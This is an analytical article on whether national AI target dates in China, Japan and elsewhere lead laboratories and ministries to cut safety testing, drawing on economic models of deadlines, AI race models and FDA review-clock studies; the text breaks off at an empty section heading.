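# National AI deadlines and safety testing in laboratories and ministries

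## Which AI target dates governments have set, and what counts as cutting a corner

Many governments have set target dates for artificial intelligence (AI). A target date is a date by which a government or public body has announced it wants something built, adopted or in service. China has published target dates for becoming a leading country in AI research and for getting AI into most devices. Japan has one for robots that live alongside people, and ministries elsewhere have told schools and soldiers when a new AI tool will arrive.

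Critics of national AI deadlines say that laboratories and ministries cut safety work short to meet them. AI systems fail in ways that are hard to foresee from their design, so the people who build or buy them depend on safety work, meaning the testing, evaluation, piloting, certification and independent review that come before anyone uses the system. In a company that trains large AI models, much of this is pre-release evaluation, in which staff or outsiders probe a new model for dangerous abilities or faults. A ministry is more likely to hold a pilot, a limited trial with real users, early enough that faults can still change the decision. Most safety work comes last, so if building the system takes longer than planned and the date stays fixed, less time is left for testing. The critics' claim is hard to check because "deadline" covers several different kinds of promise, and organisations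 also neglect testing for many reasons unrelated to dates.

### Four kinds of date

A leadership date is the year by which a government promises its country will be among the best in AI, or the best. China's 2017 AI plan is the standard example. An adoption date is the year by which a government promises AI will reach a certain level of use. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, for example, sets percentage targets for adoption by 2027 and 2030.

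Launch dates, called fielding dates when soldiers are the users, are narrower because each applies to a particular system. South Korea's education ministry promised AI textbooks in classrooms from March 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration set a date for Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff. The Pentagon set dates for its Replicator drone programme and again in a January 2026 memorandum.

A review clock sets a deadline for reviewing a product but not for developing it. American drug reviewers have worked under one since the 1990s. A company can take as long as it likes to develop a medicine, and the agency then has a fixed number of months to decide on it.

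### What the Chinese texts promise

Much commentary relies on China's AI target dates and paraphrases them loosely. The dates come from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the goal for 2020 is AI "in step with globally advanced levels". The goal for 2025 is major breakthroughs in basic theory and a world-leading level in some technologies and applications. By 2030, "China's AI theories, technologies, and applications should achieve world-leading levels", with the intended result of "making China the world's primary AI innovation center". The legal database behind China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists the plan as still valid and gives a softer summary, in which Chinese AI will "generally be world-leading"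 by 2030.

China's 2030 goal does not specify a system that must be ready on a given day. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney summarises the goal as becoming "a global AI leader by 2030", leaving out the innovation centre and the list of areas in which China is to lead. In DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, the translators called the plan "packed with vagaries and grandiose ambitions", though they also found real signals in it.

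China's 2017 plan called for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that the industry minister put the sector's size in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. If his figure covers the same companies as the plan's, China passed the 2030 target five years early, and it is difficult to see how such an easily met target reduced anyone's testing. The plan also set a deadline for safety work, with China to have "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025.

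The AI Plus opinions, which China's State Council released on 26 August 2025, set targets for AI use. The name refers to combining AI with a sector, such as manufacturing or health care. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets a target for the "penetration rate" of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and robots, and agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. By 2030, AI is also meant to be "comprehensively empowering high-quality development", and the "intelligent economy" is meant to be a major source of growth. The goal for 2035, which has no percentage, is for China to have "fully entered the new intelligent economy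 and smart society development stage".

It is not clear what the 70% is a percentage of. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the 2027 target as covering devices, agents and applications, a much broader category. Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS describes the 2035 goal as "ubiquitous deployment" in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, but the translated text has no equivalent phrase. The State Council published no measure of penetration with the opinions, and the USSC found no guidance on how to measure it.

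Officials have since published figures that cannot all measure the same thing. In December 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, put AI penetration in key industries above 80%. Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official who put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30%. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) gives a penetration rate above 50% for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. By the planning agency's figure, China beat its 2027 target a year early, but by the industry ministry's it is less than halfway there. Neither figure is explicitly about terminals and agents.

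Some of the plans that followed set countable targets, which officials can visibly miss. ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the industry ministry set a target of getting AI development platforms into more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, along with 100 flagship agent applications.

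The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, did not strengthen the AI Plus percentage targets. The National People's Congress adopted the plan on 12 March 2026, according to China Briefing's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, and CGTN (2026) reported its publication the next day. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The table of twenty main indicators in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, has no line for AI penetration. The closest indicator is the share of core digital industries in the economy, which is due to rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. The AI chapters commit the government to carrying out AI Plus in full but do not repeat its percentages. They also call for language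 models in government offices "in a safe, prudent, and orderly manner" and for stronger security assessment. The plan gave AI Plus political standing and a claim on resources, but no new deadline.

### A date in 2050

Japan's best-known AI date, 2050, belongs to a moonshot, a research goal set so far ahead that its funders expect many of the projects to fail. The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* aims for robots that learn for themselves and "act alongside human beings" by 2050, with interim targets such as robots that over 90% of people feel comfortable with, under certain conditions, by 2030. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's *The basic approach for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018) calls for research "without fear of failure". The accompanying guidelines for health projects let the government change a goal and let programme directors stop projects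 that look unlikely to produce results. Japan revised Goal 3 in December 2025 to favour general-purpose humanoid robots, according to Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world*.

A project manager working towards 2050 has little reason to skip a test this year. Pressure to do so is more likely to come from promises to put AI into use sooner, such as the one reported in eWeek's *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040*. Those robots would work in hospitals and care homes, and they still have to be shown to be safe outside controlled demonstrations.

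### Who answers for a missed date

Cabinets tend to set leadership and adoption dates, while ministers and agency heads set most launch dates. Review deadlines usually come from a legislature, or from a bargain between an agency and the industry it regulates. It is less clear who is held responsible when a date is missed. For the 2017 plan, China's State Council created an office inside the science ministry and asked for annual and interim assessments. For AI Plus, it told the planning agency to coordinate the work and every region and department to "ensure effective execution". Neither document contains a penalty. The five-year plan separates binding indicators (years of schooling, carbon emissions, grain capacity) from indicative ones. The government assigns responsibility for the binding indicators down the hierarchy. Industrial development is indicative, and the government undertakes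 only to create favourable conditions for it.

Sheehan thinks the exact targets hardly matter. In his account, everyone below the leadership responds to its call, and officials can expect better performance marks and faster promotion for almost anything they do to advance the favoured technology. Arcesati likewise reads the 70% and 90% figures as aspirations that guide the efforts of officials and firms. That makes them soft deadlines, but they can still cause harm. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in the DigiChina forum, describes local governments racing to build data centres to hit regional and national targets, often without regard to grid capacity or actual demand. This is good evidence that Chinese officials rush to meet numerical targets, but it does not show whether they cut safety tests to do so.

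A public deadline is harder to move than a private one because more people notice the delay. A manager can move a private date in a meeting. Once a minister has announced a date, schools draw up timetables around it, suppliers hire people and political opponents take note, so moving it means explaining the delay to all of them. Changing China's five-year plan requires approval from the Communist Party's Central Committee and then from the legislature's Standing Committee. Reduced testing, however, can't be seen on launch day and may go unnoticed for years. An official who is running late therefore has to weigh the certain embarrassment of moving the date now against the possible embarrassment of reduced testing being discovered later.

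That reasoning holds only where outsiders can tell that a date has been missed. They can see whether the textbooks are in the classroom in March, but no one will be able to name the day on which China's penetration rate failed to reach 70%. Launch dates and review clocks are therefore likely to put the most pressure on testing, and leadership dates the least. The pressure also depends on slack, the spare time between the expected finish of the work and the date. With enough slack, even a very public date puts no pressure on testers.

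### What counts as cutting a corner

An organisation cuts a corner when it shortens, skips, waives or postpones past launch a check that its own rules or plan called for. An auditor could use this definition, whereas "rushed" is too vague to check. Suppose a ministry plans a six-month pilot of a tutoring program in fifty schools. It shortens the check if the pilot lasts six weeks, skips it if no pilot takes place and nobody records why, and waives it if an official gives formal permission to proceed without one. It postpones the check past launch if the pilot starts after every school in the country already has the program, too late for the results to prevent the launch.

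The four forms leave different evidence. A waiver produces a signed document and may be lawful, even sensible. A skipped test may leave only a gap in the files. A shortened test is the easiest to misjudge, because testers with better tools can do the same work in less time, so a reviewer has to check whether they covered fewer cases or the same cases faster.

Tying the definition to an organisation's own rules keeps the critic's preferences out of it, but also means that skipping a check doesn't count as cutting a corner if no rule required it. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes in the DigiChina forum what the five-year plan calls "trigger-based regulation", in which regulators let a new technology go ahead and step in when concrete risks appear. A government could meet every date that way with very little testing and still cut no corners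 under this definition. The definition will therefore undercount in places with few rules, and cases where a government drops a requirement because of a date need separate attention.

### Telling the date apart from other causes

If an auditor finds a skipped test in a project that had a target date, the date is only one possible cause. Commercial competition is the obvious alternative in AI. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that China's technology giants had put great effort and money into AI well before the government set targets, so a laboratory that hurries out a model may be responding to another laboratory rather than to the State Council. Budget cuts are another possible cause. Sheehan cites figures in which Chinese fiscal revenue falls from about 25% of the economy in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, and an office that cannot pay testers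 will go without tests whether or not it has a deadline. Enthusiasm can also make people rush without a deadline. The economist Zhu Keli, quoted by Xinhua, warned in December 2026 that education, health care and public administration should avoid "a rush to jump on the bandwagon". Finally, some agencies do not know how to test an AI system and would not have done it properly with ten more years.

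Three tests help to separate the date from these rivals.

1. Timing: the government announced the date before the organisation dropped the check.
2. Link: documents or witnesses connect the dropped check to the date.
3. Comparison: a similar project without the date kept the check.

The timing test is easy to apply and rules out more cases than one might expect. Sheehan recalls that local governments and state-owned companies in China rushed to adopt the language model DeepSeek in early 2025. The AI Plus percentages came out that August, so the 70% target was not the reason for any checks those offices neglected in the spring. Passing the test proves little, though, because in a country with a standing plan nearly everything happens after some target has been announced.

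The link test is stronger, but it is weakened by the motives of the people involved, since staff who cut a corner have good reason to blame a deadline from above and a minister has good reason to deny it. A memo written at the time to request a waiver because the launch is three weeks away is better evidence than an interview given after the failure.

Only the comparison test can rule out competition, money, enthusiasm and incompetence as alternative explanations, provided the two projects shared them. Evidence on AI will fail this test most often, because governments rarely run the same project both with and without a deadline. A list of disasters that had deadlines can't replace the comparison, because it selects on the outcome and leaves out projects that had the same deadline, kept their tests and opened on time.

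## Formal models of deadlines and skipped testing

A fixed date can weaken testing even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a ministry has 24 months to put an AI system into service, and plans 15 months of building, 6 of testing and 3 of independent review. If building takes 18 months and the launch date and review period stay the same, only 3 months remain for testing.

Suppose also that testers find each remaining fault at a rate of 0.3 a month, so they find about 26% of the remaining faults every month. The share still undetected after t months is exp(−0.3t), which is 41% after three months and 17% after six. A system that had 100 faults when testing began would go into service with about 41 of them instead of 17, so an overrun of one fifth in building multiplies the number of missed faults by about two and a half.

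### What the arithmetic assumes

The result depends heavily on the detection rate. For obscure faults, which testers find at a rate of 0.05 a month, cutting the test from six months to three raises the undetected share only from 74% to 86%, because six months of testing would have missed most of them anyway. For obvious faults, with a rate of 1 a month, the share rises from 0.2% to 5%. Halving a six-month test can add at most 25 percentage points to the undetected share, and the example, with a rate of 0.3, comes within one point of that maximum.

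The calculation also takes the whole overrun out of testing time, which is realistic for software. DX's *Time Pressure in Software Development* summarises a literature review which found that researchers most often report the effects of time pressure in quality assurance. If the minister instead postponed the launch by three months, the undetected share would stay at 17%.

A ministry could hire more testers, though probably with diminishing returns. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race to build AI with general human-level abilities, and uses the same exponential curve for what developers learn about safety over time. In a proposed extension, spending raises the learning rate, but each additional amount raises it by less. If extra staff raised the testers' rate by half, to 0.45, three months of work would leave 26% of the faults undetected.

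The formula also treats every fault found as fixed. A team that finds a serious fault a week before launch may have no time to repair it, so the true figure under a fixed date is probably worse than 41%.

The ministry could instead cut scope. The full system takes 18 months to build, so a sixth of it is unfinished after 15 months. If the ministry drops that sixth, the testers get their full six months back. If faults are spread evenly, they have about 83 to look for and miss about 14. The ministry then launches on time, with fewer undetected faults than under its original plan. This works only if the unfinished part can be removed without affecting the rest and the minister has not specifically promised it. A trained AI model is hard to divide this way, but a ministry can still launch in fewer subjects or schools.

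### Why developers hide a delay

The arithmetic doesn't explain why a team would shorten its testing when it could report that it is late. The best-known explanation comes from Robert Austin of Harvard Business School, who modelled software developers in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). The developers in his model care about quality but fear for their careers if they miss a deadline. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from the society that published the paper, retells his example of a team that ran late on software for a new factory. The developers took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the system crashed a few months later, which cost more than installing it late would have.

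In Austin's model, two developers report to one manager, who cannot detect shortcuts. Each developer has a probability p of receiving an unrealistic deadline, which she can meet only by taking a shortcut, and she does not know whether her colleague has one too. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) sets out the penalties. A developer who reports a delay while her colleague appears to be on time receives a career penalty, C. Shortcuts damage the firm's reputation, and each developer's penalty for this is Q1 if only one of them takes a shortcut and Q2 if both do. C is larger than Q2, which is larger than Q1.

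Suppose a developer with an unrealistic deadline expects her colleague to be honest about delays. Reporting her own delay embarrasses her only if the colleague's deadline was realistic, which has probability 1 − p, so her expected loss is (1 − p)C. A shortcut reduces her payoff by Q1. Honesty is therefore at least as good for her as a shortcut once p reaches 1 − Q1/C. If C is 4 and Q1 is 2, the threshold is 0.5.

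The threshold explains why adding a moderate amount of slack can cause shortcuts. If 60% of deadlines are unrealistic, a developer loses 1.6 by reporting a delay and 2 by taking a shortcut, so she reports. If the manager then adds slack until only 40% are unrealistic, she loses 2.4 by reporting, so she takes the shortcut. Delays have become rarer, so a developer who admits to one stands out more. Enough slack to make every deadline realistic would end the shortcuts. Austin's oddest result, which follows from the same reasoning, is that a manager can also remove the motive for shortcuts by setting very aggressive deadlines, because being late carries little stigma when nearly everyone is late.

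However, honesty above the threshold is only one possible outcome. A developer who expects her colleague to hide delays is certain to incur C if she reports one, and does better by taking a shortcut, no matter how common unrealistic deadlines are. Austin's prediction assumes that she and her colleague settle on the outcome that is better for both.

Basten and colleagues tested Austin's prediction on software students at a German university, with penalties set so that his theory put the threshold at 0.5. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between the options for money. In the second, 124 students wrote simple web pages. As the share of tasks with unrealistic deadlines rose from 40% to 90%, more of the students who faced one made the honest choice to deliver full quality and accept the delay. Their share rose from 25% to 79% in the first experiment and from 43% to 60% in the second.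 Basten and colleagues read this as support for Austin's theory, but with a higher threshold than it predicts.

Their own counts also support a less favourable reading. Every shortcut harms the people who use the system, and more unrealistic deadlines mean more occasions to take one. As a share of all tasks, shortcuts fell from 30% to 19% in the first experiment. In the second, the only one with real programming, they rose from 26% to 36%, so a manager who followed Austin's advice there would have ended up with more shortcuts.

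The advice is also poorly suited to public target dates. According to INFORMS, Austin suggests that managers keep a padded estimate for planning and a separate, tight deadline to motivate developers. A minister's launch date has to serve as both, because schools and suppliers plan around it. A national launch also tends to stand alone, so a delay is more noticeable than it would be among many late projects. By Austin's reasoning, a government that announces many dates and misses most of them would harm testing less than one that nearly always meets its dates.

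### Penalties, inspections and early warnings

Austin's manager cannot see shortcuts, but the client in *Shortcuts in Complex Engineering Systems* (Garber and Paté‐Cornell, 2012) can look for them. The paper uses a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal, here the client) relies on another (the agent) whose actions are partly hidden. The agent chooses how hard to work to stay on schedule and may take an illicit shortcut. The client uses a probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates how likely shortcuts are to make the system fail, to choose payments, penalties and inspections. Garber and Paté‐Cornell find that shortcuts depend closely on these incentives and on the effort the agent is willing to make from the start of the project. An auditor who studies only the last weeks before a launch could therefore miss much of the cause.

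Suppose, for illustration, that being late costs a contractor 10 and being caught taking a shortcut costs him 40. He stays honest if inspectors catch more than one shortcut in four. Garber and Paté‐Cornell also give their agent limited liability, which caps how much he can lose. If the cap is 15, inspectors have to catch more than two shortcuts in three. If a minister then announces the date on television and the cost of being late doubles to 20, even certain detection no longer deters the contractor, because the penalty is smaller than the cost of delay. An inspector could still stop him by blocking the launch, because the shortcut would no longer let him launch on time.

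Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, find that regular inspections work best when the agent's effort mainly brings a success closer, and random ones when it mainly prevents a breakdown. Much safety work is preventive, which suggests that random inspections would suit it better than a single check just before an announced launch, which is almost entirely predictable.

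Ministers would rather hear early that a project is slipping, but early warnings are hard to obtain. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, show that a principal can get an honest early warning at no extra cost only if she will not use it to intervene in a way that affects the outcome. If she does intervene, the project's result depends less on the agent's original effort, so it is harder to reward him for that effort. A ministry usually wants the warning in order to step in, so it has to bear an extra cost to get an honest one.

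*Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) works out one such payment for a contractor who can hide delays or invent setbacks. The client's best contract has a soft deadline, which the client may extend repeatedly, and a larger reward for finishing early. But the project can run over by any amount and still be cancelled. A publicly announced launch date makes this contract hard to use, because each extension becomes news.

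### Why a visible date crowds out testing

A deadline can damage testing even when no one is being deceptive. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A familiar application is the teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores and who therefore spends less time on anything that isn't tested. The employee divides effort according to the personal benefit from each task. If working more on one task makes it harder to work on another, rewarding the task that is easier to measure draws effort away from the other.

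For two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, the best reward per unit of measured performance is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the visible and hidden tasks. The C terms describe how the employee's cost of effort rises, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of hidden effort that one extra unit of visible effort displaces. The denominator makes the reward smaller when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the employee dislikes risk (r). If an extra hour on the visible task displaces half an hour on the hidden one, and an hour of hidden work is worth twice as much, the numerator is zero. The employer then does best to pay a fixed wage, with no reward for the task it can measure. The model can explain fixed wages even in jobs with good measures of output.

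It is much easier to measure whether a team launched on time than how thoroughly it tested. A minister who praises teams for launching on time therefore draws staff away from testing, even if all the staff are honest and the minister also cares about safety. Promotion or a minister's goodwill can have the same effect as a bonus. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes moving from narrow models of performance pay to a broader view, in which employees have many tasks and firms make extensive use of non-financial instruments.

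The model implies two remedies besides dropping the deadline. A ministry can make the hidden task visible, for example by publishing test results, although staff may then neglect whatever the published tests leave out. It can also give the two tasks to different people. Holmström and Milgrom argue for grouping easily measured work in some jobs and hard-to-measure work in others, which supports using testers whose careers do not depend on the launch.

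### Races between rivals

The models so far need only one organisation. AI race models add competitors, and many build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

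If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The same cut raises the risk of disaster by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), and if that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, when they dislike each other more, and when capability matters less relative to risk-taking.

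Knowledge changes the result because it tells teams when gambling is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader gambles if the second team is close behind. With two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 2, enmity 1 | μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
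| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the danger is lowest when competitors know no one's capabilities, including their own. If they know their own, also knowing their rivals' raises the danger in the first column but lowers it in the second, where enmity is lower and capability matters less.

Teams in the public case know exactly how capable their rivals are, but a rival's announced date doesn't give them that knowledge. Other governments can learn from China's goal for 2030 what China wants, but very little about how close it is, and any government can easily announce an equally ambitious year. The date could still raise the danger by increasing enmity, if it persuades other countries that losing would be worse than they had thought, or by increasing n, if it draws in new competitors. With two uninformed teams and μ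 at 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50%, although nobody has learned anything about anyone's capability.

A deadline becomes informative once visible progress backs it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability only after observing verifiable evidence of it. The warning helps defenders but also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, so a rival may bring forward its next investment. Announcing a deadline alongside a working prototype could have the same effect.

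Economists also disagree about whether information is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, and in between either can happen. Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other, so secrecy does them less harm. The newer model seems closer to real AI development, which goes on for years. It gives governments a reason to want verified milestones from their rivals, which a target date alone does not provide.

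Experimental evidence fits the idea that perceived position matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If officials behave the same way, a rival's deadline would do the most harm in a country that already believes it is losing.

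### A race model with a deadline in it

Most race models don't include a deadline. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is an exception, although its deadline represents a rival's ability to catch up rather than a government's announcement. In its model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable AI, and safety research. A regulator promises that the monthly risk of irreversibly losing control of AI will stay below a ceiling, and that no advance in capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

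Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how long the laboratory needs, at minimum, to learn enough about safety. Safety knowledge S multiplies the risk by exp(−S), much as testing reduced the undetected faults in the ministry's project. If the final system's monthly risk without safety knowledge is h and the ceiling is c, S must be at least ln(h/c). Dividing ln(h/c) by the fastest possible rate of learning gives the shortest time in which the laboratory can comply.

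In Gan's main scenario, h is about 57 times c, so the laboratory needs 4.05 units of knowledge. It can learn at most 0.236 units a month, so it needs at least 17.2 months. The schedule allows 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. But nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it produces less than 57% of the assumed amount, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no plan can keep both promises. Gan takes the main inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The inequality holds even if those judgments are wrong.

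A deadline that leaves less than the minimum learning time would produce an unsafe system even if Austin's developers were perfectly honest and the ministry's testers perfectly protected. Adding testers helps only up to a point. In Gan's scenario, multiplying safety research's share of computing power by 20 makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

In the main scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe most, by 60 percentage points, if it comes at the start. Later overruns also could not shorten it, as they could the ministry's testing. The benefit depends on whether knowledge gained from early systems still applies to later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as systems become more capable, the same pause reduces the risk by 44 points. Such a loss is a concern for AI because a new version may fail in ways that tests of the old one could not have revealed.

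Gan also finds that extra time may not reduce risk and can even increase it. If the laboratory learned nothing from safety research, one rule that slows development by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the laboratory would operate each dangerous system for longer.

### What the models predict

If the models are right, projects that finish building late should test less than projects with the same deadline that finish building on time. Launches should bunch just before the deadline, and systems launched then should later show more faults than similar systems launched at other times. Economists have looked for this pattern in drug approvals, where a review clock sets the deadline.

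The multitask model predicts that organisations facing a deadline will keep the checks that outsiders can see and cut back on the rest. A ministry would be more likely to shorten a pilot than to skip it, since a missing pilot is easier to notice than a shallow one. Publishing test results, or giving an independent tester the power to stop a launch, should weaken the deadline's effect on testing.

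The models also help to separate the effect of deadlines from that of commercial competition. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams cut safety because of their rivals, even without a deadline. In Austin's model and the multitask model, a visible deadline is enough to make a ministry with no competitors cut testing. Civil ministries therefore offer a cleaner test of the critics' claim than AI companies do. If a company drops tests shortly after a competitor's release but doesn't change its testing after a government announcement, the race model explains its behaviour better than the deadline models do.

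A deadline should do no harm in several cases. The project may have enough slack to absorb the overrun, or the team may be able to drop features and keep its tests. Whoever approves the launch may gain nothing from meeting the deadline and have the power to refuse. Or the career penalty in Austin's model may be close to zero, which leaves no reason to hide a delay. Japan's 2050 goal fits this last case, as does China's 2030 goal, at least until a lower level of government turns it into an earlier target of its own.

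A deadline could even improve testing. *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces* (Kim, 2025) presents a model in which the principal has to commit to a deadline to limit shirking. Without a deadline, builders may put off work and use up money that would have paid for tests. If a deadline makes them start sooner and finish early enough to leave more time for testing, a comparison of similar projects would find better testing in those with deadlines.

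## Statistical studies of drug reviewers and buyers working to a date

The models predict that decisions will bunch before a deadline and that more problems will follow. Researchers have looked for this pattern most thoroughly in drug regulation, where regulators make hundreds of similar decisions, each with a recorded date, and doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harms for years after a drug goes on sale.

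### The review clock

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it took too long to review drugs it eventually approved. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which manufacturers would pay fees to help employ reviewers and the FDA, in return, accepted deadlines.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes how the FDA's review clock worked until 2008. Once a company submitted its application, the agency had six months to review a priority drug, meaning one that improved significantly on existing treatments or had no satisfactory alternative. It had 12 months to review a standard drug, until a 1997 law cut the limit to ten. The agency had to finish nine reviews in ten on time or risk losing tens of millions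 of dollars in fees. Once a review was late, it could no longer count towards the target, so reviewers had less reason to hurry.

A reviewer who ran short of time could always meet the deadline by rejecting the drug. Any theory that deadlines lead reviewers to approve dangerous drugs has to explain why they didn't reject more drugs instead.

The 1992 law also brought in money for staff, which makes it hard to judge the deadlines by comparing drugs from before and after. Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines or the money made reviews faster. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. A 2003 study led by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter credited the extra staff, and found that every 100 additional people cut approval times by 3.3 months. Olson found in 2004 that user fees cut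 the average review by 34% over and above the effect of added resources. Safety studies therefore mostly compare drugs approved close to the deadline with others reviewed under the same law.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first such comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They found that the FDA approved more drugs shortly before its deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely to have safety problems once on sale. Carpenter's larger 2012 study covers a longer period.

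Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, estimating how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review if it had not already done so. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the deadline existed show no peak in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth after the deadline changed to ten. The change in deadline seems the only plausible explanation for this shift, although the drop in likelihood after the ten-month deadline was too small to be statistically significant.

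They then studied 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, comparing those approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others. They adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. The drugs approved just before the deadline had 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If manufacturers withdrew 2% of the other drugs, for example, they would have withdrawn about 12% of those approved just before the deadline. The odds of a new black-box warning, the FDA's label for serious dangers, were 3.27 times as high, and safety alerts were also more common. Manufacturers were somewhat more likely to discontinue a dosage form of these drugs, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

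These estimates are very imprecise. The standard errors in the paper imply a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for black-box warnings. The data therefore suggest some increase in risk but give little indication of its size, and the estimate of 6.92 for withdrawals is too uncertain to base a policy on.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and may consult outside experts. A label tells doctors who should not take the drug and what to watch for, so a careless one can make an otherwise acceptable drug dangerous. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors warned of a rush to finalise labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under a deadline were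 less likely to go before an advisory committee than those reviewed without one. Among drugs approved close to the deadline, the evidence for this was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

They did not test this explanation directly. They measured harm after approval, and nobody observed which checks the reviewers had shortened. Leaving out an advisory committee may not count as cutting a corner if no rule required the FDA to convene one.

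A rival explanation is that hard cases take longer. A reviewer can settle a clear-cut application early and still be arguing over a doubtful one as the deadline approaches. Approvals of doubtful drugs would then cluster near the deadline, and those drugs would cause more harm later even if nobody had rushed. Controlling for priority status and the number of existing treatments removes some of this problem, but one drug's trial results can be far more worrying than those of another drug for the same disease.

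Carpenter and colleagues partly answer this question in a supplementary analysis. They compared drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the deadline was introduced, and the result held. This is close to the comparison needed, because both periods had slow, difficult cases but only one had the deadline. However, the two groups come from different decades, and detection of side effects improved in between.

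### The dispute over the result

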